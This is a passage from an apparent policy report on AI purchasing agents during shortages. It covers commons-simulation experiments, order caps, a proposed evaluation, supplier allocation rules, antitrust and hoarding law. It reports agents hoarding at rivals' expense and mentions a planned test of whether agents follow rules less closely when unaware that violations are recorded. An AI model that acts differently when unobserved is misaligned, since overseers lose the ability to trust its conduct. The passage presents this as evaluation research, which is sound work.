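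If each agent takes 10 units from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills completely. If each tries to take 12 every round, the stock falls to 80, then to 40, and runs out in the third round.

Most groups in the original study exhausted the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models' inability to think through the long-term consequences of their actions. Larger closed models sustained the resource more often, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). Piatti and colleagues also found that telling each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was about to take helped. This hint, which they call universalization, gives the agent the result of a calculation it hadn't made, without changing its goal.

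Newer models still have trouble when supply shrinks. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs 7 units a round to survive. In some runs, the agents could propose and vote on binding rules written as short programs. Each figure in the table comes from 40 runs.

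| Lake's capacity | At least one agent lasted to the end | Nobody starved | Nobody starved, with rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 72.5% | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |

Rule-making seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although that difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. It had no clear effect when the lake shrank, which is when other users most need protection.

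Two changes each raised the last figure from 2.5% to 27.5%. One gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, and in 10 of the 11 successful runs all five agents stayed in the group. The other let the models reason for longer, and in all 11 successful runs members were removed from the group. The two changes would score the same on a test that counted only starvation.

GovSim tests foresight better than it tests concern for rivals. Overfishing eventually hurts the agent that does it, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back. Hospital A's extra order does not reduce what the factory makes next week, so better foresight alone would not make hospital A's agent leave more for hospital B. Better reasoning may not be enough in any case. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

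### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | What the firm needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A clear statement of whose costs count | The agent accepts the goal but misjudges supply, or responds unpredictably to the wording |
| Shared data | Current figures from other firms | Extra data confuses the agent, or a low stock figure starts a run on the supplier |
| Training | A realistic simulator, the costs of everyone who should count, and a model the firm can modify | The agent ignores buyers missing from the simulator, or selfish rivals exploit it |
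| Hard limit | An estimate of normal need | The limit blocks a justified order, or is too loose to matter |

Instructions take the least effort to add and are the easiest to undo. In Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing raised the share of agents willing to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. An instruction to consider other buyers may have a large effect in one prompt and almost none in another. Piche and colleagues also tried telling a model to reciprocate, which worked in a simple two-choice game but did not produce reliable cooperation when the agents divided goods.

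A hard limit on order size works however the agent reasons, but someone has to set it. In the earlier shortage, the supplier divides 80 units in proportion to orders, and hospitals A and B each need 50. According to *Supply Chain Networks*, a buyer's best order is its need divided by the share of its order that it expects to receive, up to the most it can order. A hard limit on the agent lowers that maximum.

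| | A receives | B receives | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A orders 100, B orders 50 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 3 | 1,167 |
| A is capped at 60, B orders 50 | 43.6 | 36.4 | 318 | 682 |
| A is capped at 60, B orders 100 | 30 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both are capped at 60 | 40 | 40 | 500 | 500 |

Hospital A's cap protects hospital B but leaves A exposed if B has no cap. If both have caps, their orders exceed their needs by a total of 20 units instead of 100, so the supplier can estimate demand much more accurately.

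The same cap can cause a shortage when supply is normal. Suppose an outbreak raises hospital A's need to 75 units while hospital B needs 40, and the supplier has its usual 120. That is enough for both, but the cap leaves hospital A 15 units short, at a cost of 750, while 20 units go unsold.

A loose cap avoids this problem but may have no effect. In MANGO Arena, Amar set a limit of 60 units per order, five times average customer demand, and blocked orders that a company could not pay for. The program blocked only nine of the three models' 864 decisions, none of them for exceeding the limit. The models' orders still varied far more than demand.

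A firm could instead set a fairly tight cap and have a person review anything above it. That would let hospital A's outbreak order through, provided the reviewer acts quickly and checks what the supplier has left. A reviewer who looks only at the hospital's stock would also approve a panic order.

### A test for an ordering agent

Each of these simulations omits something important. Joo and colleagues used true and false warnings but had no rival buyers. Cui and colleagues simulated shortages with only one buyer. Zheng and colleagues had 20 rival buyers but no supply shocks. A firm could combine true and false warnings, supply shocks and rival buyers in one simulation to test an agent before letting it place real orders.

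In each game, the agent would run hospital A. One rival hospital would order only what it needs, another would inflate its orders whenever supply looked short, and a third would run a copy of the agent. Supply would normally exceed total need by a fifth, but in half the games it would fall well below need for three weeks.

| | Supply holds | Supply falls |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | The agent should order close to its need | It should not inflate its orders |
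| Early warning | It should add little and stop when the warning ends | It should build stock while there is some to spare, then draw on it |

The warnings should come true as often as their stated probabilities imply. If every warning came true, an agent that always stocked up would look better than it is. False alarms caused much of the loss in the experiment by Joo and colleagues.

To separate the warning's effect from chance, Joo and colleagues reused each model's earlier answer whenever that model received exactly the same prompt, so the games with and without a warning were identical until the warning appeared. They also left the beer game's name out of the prompt to make models less likely to recognise a famous exercise.

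The firm should then replay every game with a simple order-up-to policy in hospital A's place. The difference in the other hospitals' unfilled orders is an estimate of the harm the agent causes. It should record three results for each game:

- hospital A's own cost
- the number of units the other hospitals needed but did not get
- the number of units hospital A held unused while another hospital was short, counted only up to the size of that shortage

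In the first example in this report, hospital A had 30 units left over and hospital B was 10 short, so the third figure would be 10. If hospital A had ordered 70, the figure would have been zero, even though hospital A would still have had 20 spare units. This measure therefore doesn't penalise safety stock that nobody else needs.

Two further checks could help explain a bad result. Joo and colleagues suggest testing whether the agent orders less when more goods are already on the way. Amar recommends recording failed calls to the model separately from its decisions. She also plans to test whether agents follow rules less closely when nobody tells them that violations are recorded. That test would be worth including here.

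The number of games needed depends on how erratic the agent is. If an agent causes a severe shortage in 5% of games, 30 games have a 21% chance of including none, and it takes about 90 games to cut that chance to 1%. Comparing average costs can take even more games. In the beer game, GPT-5 mini's costs varied so much that a firm comparing two versions would need about 160 games with each before a 10% difference in mean cost was twice its standard error.

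## What sellers and governments can do about allocation

A firm can train and limit its own agent but not its rivals'. A supplier deals with all of these agents, and the rule it uses to divide scarce goods determines whether a buyer gains by inflating its order. Governments can also punish hoarding, require companies to report shortages, and let rivals cooperate in an emergency.

### Equal shares, with leftovers passed on

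Under uniform allocation, the supplier first gives each buyer its order or an equal share of the supply, whichever is smaller. It then divides any remaining supply equally among the buyers with unfilled orders, and repeats this until it has filled every order or run out.

Suppose supply has fallen to 80 units and hospitals A and B each need 50. If the supplier divides the goods equally, each hospital gets 40, even if A orders 100. If the supplier divided them in proportion to orders, A would get 53.3 by ordering 100 while B ordered 50. Under equal division, A gains nothing by exaggerating its order, so B doesn't need to exaggerate to protect its share.

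The rule also works in the original example, where supply is 120, hospital B needs 50 and hospital A orders 80 as a precaution. An equal share is 60, so hospital B gets its 50 and hospital A gets the other 70. The Pigouvian charge described earlier also limited hospital A to 70, but the supplier had to estimate hospital B's needs to set the charge, while this rule requires only the orders.

Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, studied a supplier with limited capacity whose retailers each know their own needs. They showed that a broad class of allocation rules encourages retailers to order more than they need. They also identified a class of rules that leads retailers to order exactly what they need, which includes uniform allocation as long as the retailers do not compete for customers.

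If buyers do compete, one may over-order just to keep goods from a rival, as Liu (2012) shows in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*. Take two shops in one town. After paying the supplier, the larger shop earns an amount per unit equal to 100 minus the total number of units both shops sell. The smaller shop earns 80 minus that total per unit. With unlimited supply, the larger shop would order 40 units and the smaller shop 20. Now suppose the supplier has 64 units, enough for both orders, and uses uniform allocation.

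| | Smaller shop orders 20 | Smaller shop orders 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shop receives | 40 | 32 |
| Smaller shop receives | 20 | 32 |
| Larger shop's profit | 1,600 | 1,152 |
| Smaller shop's profit | 400 | 512 |

Shoppers do slightly better in the second case, because the shops sell 64 units instead of 60. But the supplier can no longer tell from the orders what each shop would have wanted without the limit on supply.

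Uniform allocation has two other weaknesses. First, a buyer can still stockpile up to its equal share. If hospital A needed only 30 of the 80 units, it could order 40 and leave hospital B with 40 instead of 50. Second, a buyer could open another account. If hospital A ordered 25 units through each of two accounts, it would get all 50 units it needs and hospital B would get 30. Software can open accounts easily, so the supplier has to check who is behind each one.

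### When buyers' needs differ

Equal shares can be a poor way to divide goods between a large buyer and a small one. Suppose a large hospital needs 100 units, 70 for emergencies and 30 for planned operations. A small hospital needs 40, 28 for emergencies and 12 for planned operations. Only 100 units are available. The harm from a missing unit is 50 in an emergency and 5 if it only delays an operation.

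| Rule | Large hospital receives | Small hospital receives | Emergency units missing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase limit of 50 each | 50 | 40 | 20 | 1,150 |
| Uniform allocation | 60 | 40 | 10 | 650 |
| Shares based on past use | 71.4 | 28.6 | 0 | 200 |
| Emergencies first | at least 70 | at least 28 | 0 | 200 |

The purchase limit does worst because the supplier leaves ten units unsold. Under uniform allocation, the large hospital gets those ten units but still has too few for emergencies, while the small hospital carries out all its planned operations.

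Dividing the goods in proportion to orders would give the same good result as dividing them by past use if both hospitals were honest about their needs. But if each could order up to 200 units, the large hospital would order 200 and the small one 133. They would then receive 60 and 40, as under uniform allocation, and the supplier would see orders for 333 units instead of 140.

Cachon and Lariviere proved that no allocation rule can both make honest ordering the retailers' best choice and maximise their total profit. They also found that inflated orders can lead the supplier to build more capacity than it would if orders were honest. Switching to a rule that encourages honest orders can therefore lower everyone's profits, including the retailers'. This drawback matters less in a sudden shortage, when nobody can add capacity in time.

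To put emergencies first, the supplier or a public body would have to compare a hospital's "urgent" labels with records of how it used the goods. Without this check, an agent that minimises its own hospital's costs will label every order urgent if the label brings more supply.

### Rewarding past sales and charging for cancellations

Carmakers commonly divide scarce models by turn-and-earn, in which a dealer that sells more cars now gets more later. Lee and colleagues suggested in their work on the bullwhip effect that allocation by past sales could make orders steadier. In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, another paper from 1999, Cachon and Lariviere analyzed how turn-and-earn affects dealers and suppliers.

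In their model, if supply is K and one of two dealers sold d more cars than the other last time, the leader can claim

> (K + d) / 2

and the other dealer can claim (K − d)/2. Each extra sale therefore earns half a car in a shortage, at the other dealer's expense.

Suppose a factory can make 40 cars a quarter for two dealers, and gives more cars to the dealer that sold more in the previous quarter. In a slow quarter, each dealer would normally sell 14. Dealer A spends $4,000 on discounts and sells 18. In the next quarter, each dealer wants 30 cars and makes $3,000 profit per car. Dealer A gets 22 and dealer B gets 18, so compared with an even split, A makes $6,000 more, before subtracting the $4,000 it spent, and B makes $6,000 less. If dealer B had offered the same discounts, each would have received 20 cars and both would have wasted $4,000. The factory would have sold eight more cars in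 the slow quarter than it would have without any discounts.

Cachon and Lariviere found that turn-and-earn generally raises the supplier's profit and lowers the dealers'. It tends to help the supply chain as a whole when capacity is mildly tight and to harm it when capacity is very tight. These effects don't depend on dealers sharing customers, because a dealer in Florida and one in Texas still compete for the same cars.

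A drug supplier could base each buyer's share on a year of use before the shortage, so that a late burst of buying would make little difference. But that share would be too small for a hospital whose needs had just grown. Carmakers handle a similar problem by making exceptions, for example for new dealers or for sales lost to floods and blizzards.

A cancellation fee discourages phantom orders more directly. Suppose the supplier divides 80 units in proportion to orders, keeps unfilled orders on its books, and charges for each unit a buyer later cancels. If both hospitals initially order 50 units, adding one phantom unit gets hospital A about 0.4 of a unit more, worth 20 to it. A fee of 20 would remove that gain, and each further phantom unit would gain it less than the first. A hospital whose patients recover sooner than expected would also pay the fee, so a supplier might waive it for a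 small share of each order.

Limiting the size of orders has a more modest effect. Orders can rise without end under proportional division, but *Allocation with demand competition* (2017) shows that they reach a stable level if no order may exceed the supplier's capacity. In the two-hospital example, each hospital would then order 80, still well above the 50 it needs, but the supplier would know how far orders can rise.

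### What an agent would need to know

Even under a good allocation rule, an agent has to decide how quickly to use its hospital's reserve. Suppose a hospital needs 50 units a week, receives 40 and has 30 in reserve. If supply will recover in three weeks, the hospital can carry on as normal. If recovery will take ten weeks, the hospital will have 430 units but need 500, so it should start postponing operations now to save about seven units a week.

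A buying agent needs an estimate of when supply will recover. To leave goods for other buyers, it also needs to know how much they are actually using and how much they have in stock. No single firm has all this information.

| Information | Who has it | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected recovery | The supplier | A range of dates, with regular updates |
| Real demand | Each hospital, in its records of use | A regional total |
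| Other buyers' stock | Each hospital | An order ceiling for each buyer |

A supplier may give an optimistic date to keep its customers from leaving, so a regulator that can inspect the factory would be a better source. Totals also hide each hospital's stock only if they cover enough hospitals. If the total for two hospitals is 60 units and hospital A holds 25, hospital A can work out that hospital B holds 35.

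An order ceiling mostly avoids this problem. A distributor or public agency could collect each hospital's stock and use, work out a fair division, and tell hospital A's agent only that it may order 42 units this week. The agent can then leave enough for hospital B without seeing hospital B's records. A ceiling is also less likely to set off a rush of orders than a published stock figure like the one the Shanghai stores could see, or early warnings like those that increased stockpiling in ShortageSim.

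### When rivals may cooperate

If buyers agree to order less, competition authorities may see the agreement as a cartel, even if it would help patients in a shortage. They may also object to firms sharing stock figures, because a firm that knows its rival is running out can safely charge more.

Older American antitrust guidance shows how poorly ordinary safeguards suit an emergency. It protected exchanges of price and cost data in health care if a third party collected the data, at least five providers contributed, and the figures were more than three months old. Figures that old are useless to an agent dealing with a three-week shortage. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left firms with less advice on what was safe.

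In March 2020, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer companies' questions about pandemic cooperation within seven days. In April, the Justice Department told five medical distributors by letter, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it did not intend to challenge their work with the government to find and deliver protective equipment and medicines. It sent AmerisourceBergen a similar letter later that month. The companies could not use the arrangement to raise prices or cut output, and it could last only as long as the emergency required. The letters stated the department's intentions and did not change the law.

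The European Commission took a similar approach. In April 2020 it gave Medicines for Europe, a trade group of generic drug makers, a written assurance that its members could coordinate production and supply of medicines for COVID-19 patients. It withdrew its temporary framework for such cooperation in 2022.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 also offers a more lasting route in American law. It lets the government set up voluntary agreements with private industry and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the section on voluntary agreements is one of four that do not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

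None of these arrangements covers ordering agents that start coordinating by themselves. Hospitals that want their agents to share data or hold back orders in an emergency would need to agree beforehand with the authorities on the terms, including who may see the data and when the sharing stops.

### Public powers over hoarding and shortages

The Defense Production Act also prohibits hoarding, but only of materials that the president has designated as scarce or at risk from hoarding. Under the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018), nobody may accumulate these materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption" or for resale above the prevailing market price. In March 2020, the government designated masks, ventilators and other medical supplies.

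The clause does not mention software, but it probably covers orders placed by an agent. It applies to any "person", which in the Act includes companies, and it prohibits the accumulation however the company decided on it. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, though, and prosecutors might struggle to prove one if no manager knew what the agent was buying. Hospital A's 30 spare units might also count as a reasonable reserve.

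Other parts of the Act let the government decide who gets scarce goods first. In a memo reproduced by GovInfo, President Biden ordered officials to set national priorities for infant formula ingredients during the 2022 shortage. Such an order would override whatever the buyers' agents had arranged.

Firms cannot count on these powers being available. When the Act lapsed in autumn 2025, federal agencies could not issue new contracts with priority over other orders until Congress renewed it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress has since extended the Act several times. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) reports that the latest extension, part of a stopgap law, runs only to 11 December 2026. The hoarding ban will also lapse on that date unless Congress acts.

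A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also limit the Act's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A shortage that builds slowly, like the one in memory chips, might not qualify.

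Reporting rules apply earlier, when a manufacturer expects an interruption in supply. In the US, makers of certain important drugs must tell the FDA six months ahead, or as soon as they can. The rule covers only manufacturers, so a hospital whose agent buys three months' stock in a day doesn't have to report it. Software that plans a factory's production could trigger the duty, but the manufacturer would still have to send the notice.

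The European Union's medicines agency runs a platform where companies and national authorities report on supply and shortages and, in a crisis, on estimated demand. Since 2023, a member country with a critical shortage has also been able to ask the others for spare stock through a voluntary scheme.

Governments can cause the same harm as hospital A. If one country makes companies hold large reserves inside its borders, less may be left for its neighbours. Under the Critical Medicines Act, which the European Commission proposed in March 2025, one country's measures to secure supply should not harm others. The European Parliament adopted its position on the proposal in January 2026. These rules bind companies and governments and do not set separate duties for ordering software.

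### Price-gouging laws

Most American states limit price rises in an emergency. California generally bans increases of more than 10% on essential goods after an emergency declaration, with an exception for sellers whose own costs have risen. A firm that lets software set its prices still has to comply.

The main objection to price caps is that they reduce supply and encourage hoarding. Chakraborti and Roberts (2023), in *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, used mobile-phone location data and found that price-gouging laws led to more visits to shops and more contact between shoppers. A plausible reason is that people had to search several shops for goods that had sold out. This is indirect evidence of shortages, because phone data cannot show whether a shelf was empty.

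The case for the laws is strongest when a higher price brings in little extra supply. Cabral and Xu (2021) found in *Seller Reputation and Price Gouging* that 3M masks on Amazon cost 2.7 times their 2019 price between mid-January and mid-March 2020. At the worst point, sellers who had entered the market since the start of the outbreak charged about 1.6 times as much as established sellers. Some of the new sellers may have brought in masks from elsewhere, which would have helped. Others may have bought masks from local shops to resell, which adds nothing to supply and is close to what the federal hoarding clause prohibits.

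A price cap with an exception for costs can preserve much of the incentive to bring in goods. In the earlier storm example, a distant dealer paid $450 for a generator and $150 to deliver it. A cap of 10% above the usual $500 would allow only $550, and the dealer would stay away. If the law let the dealer add the delivery cost to its usual price, it could charge $650 and earn $50 profit on each generator.

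A cap also makes the supplier's allocation rule more important, since the supplier has to ration goods whose price cannot rise.
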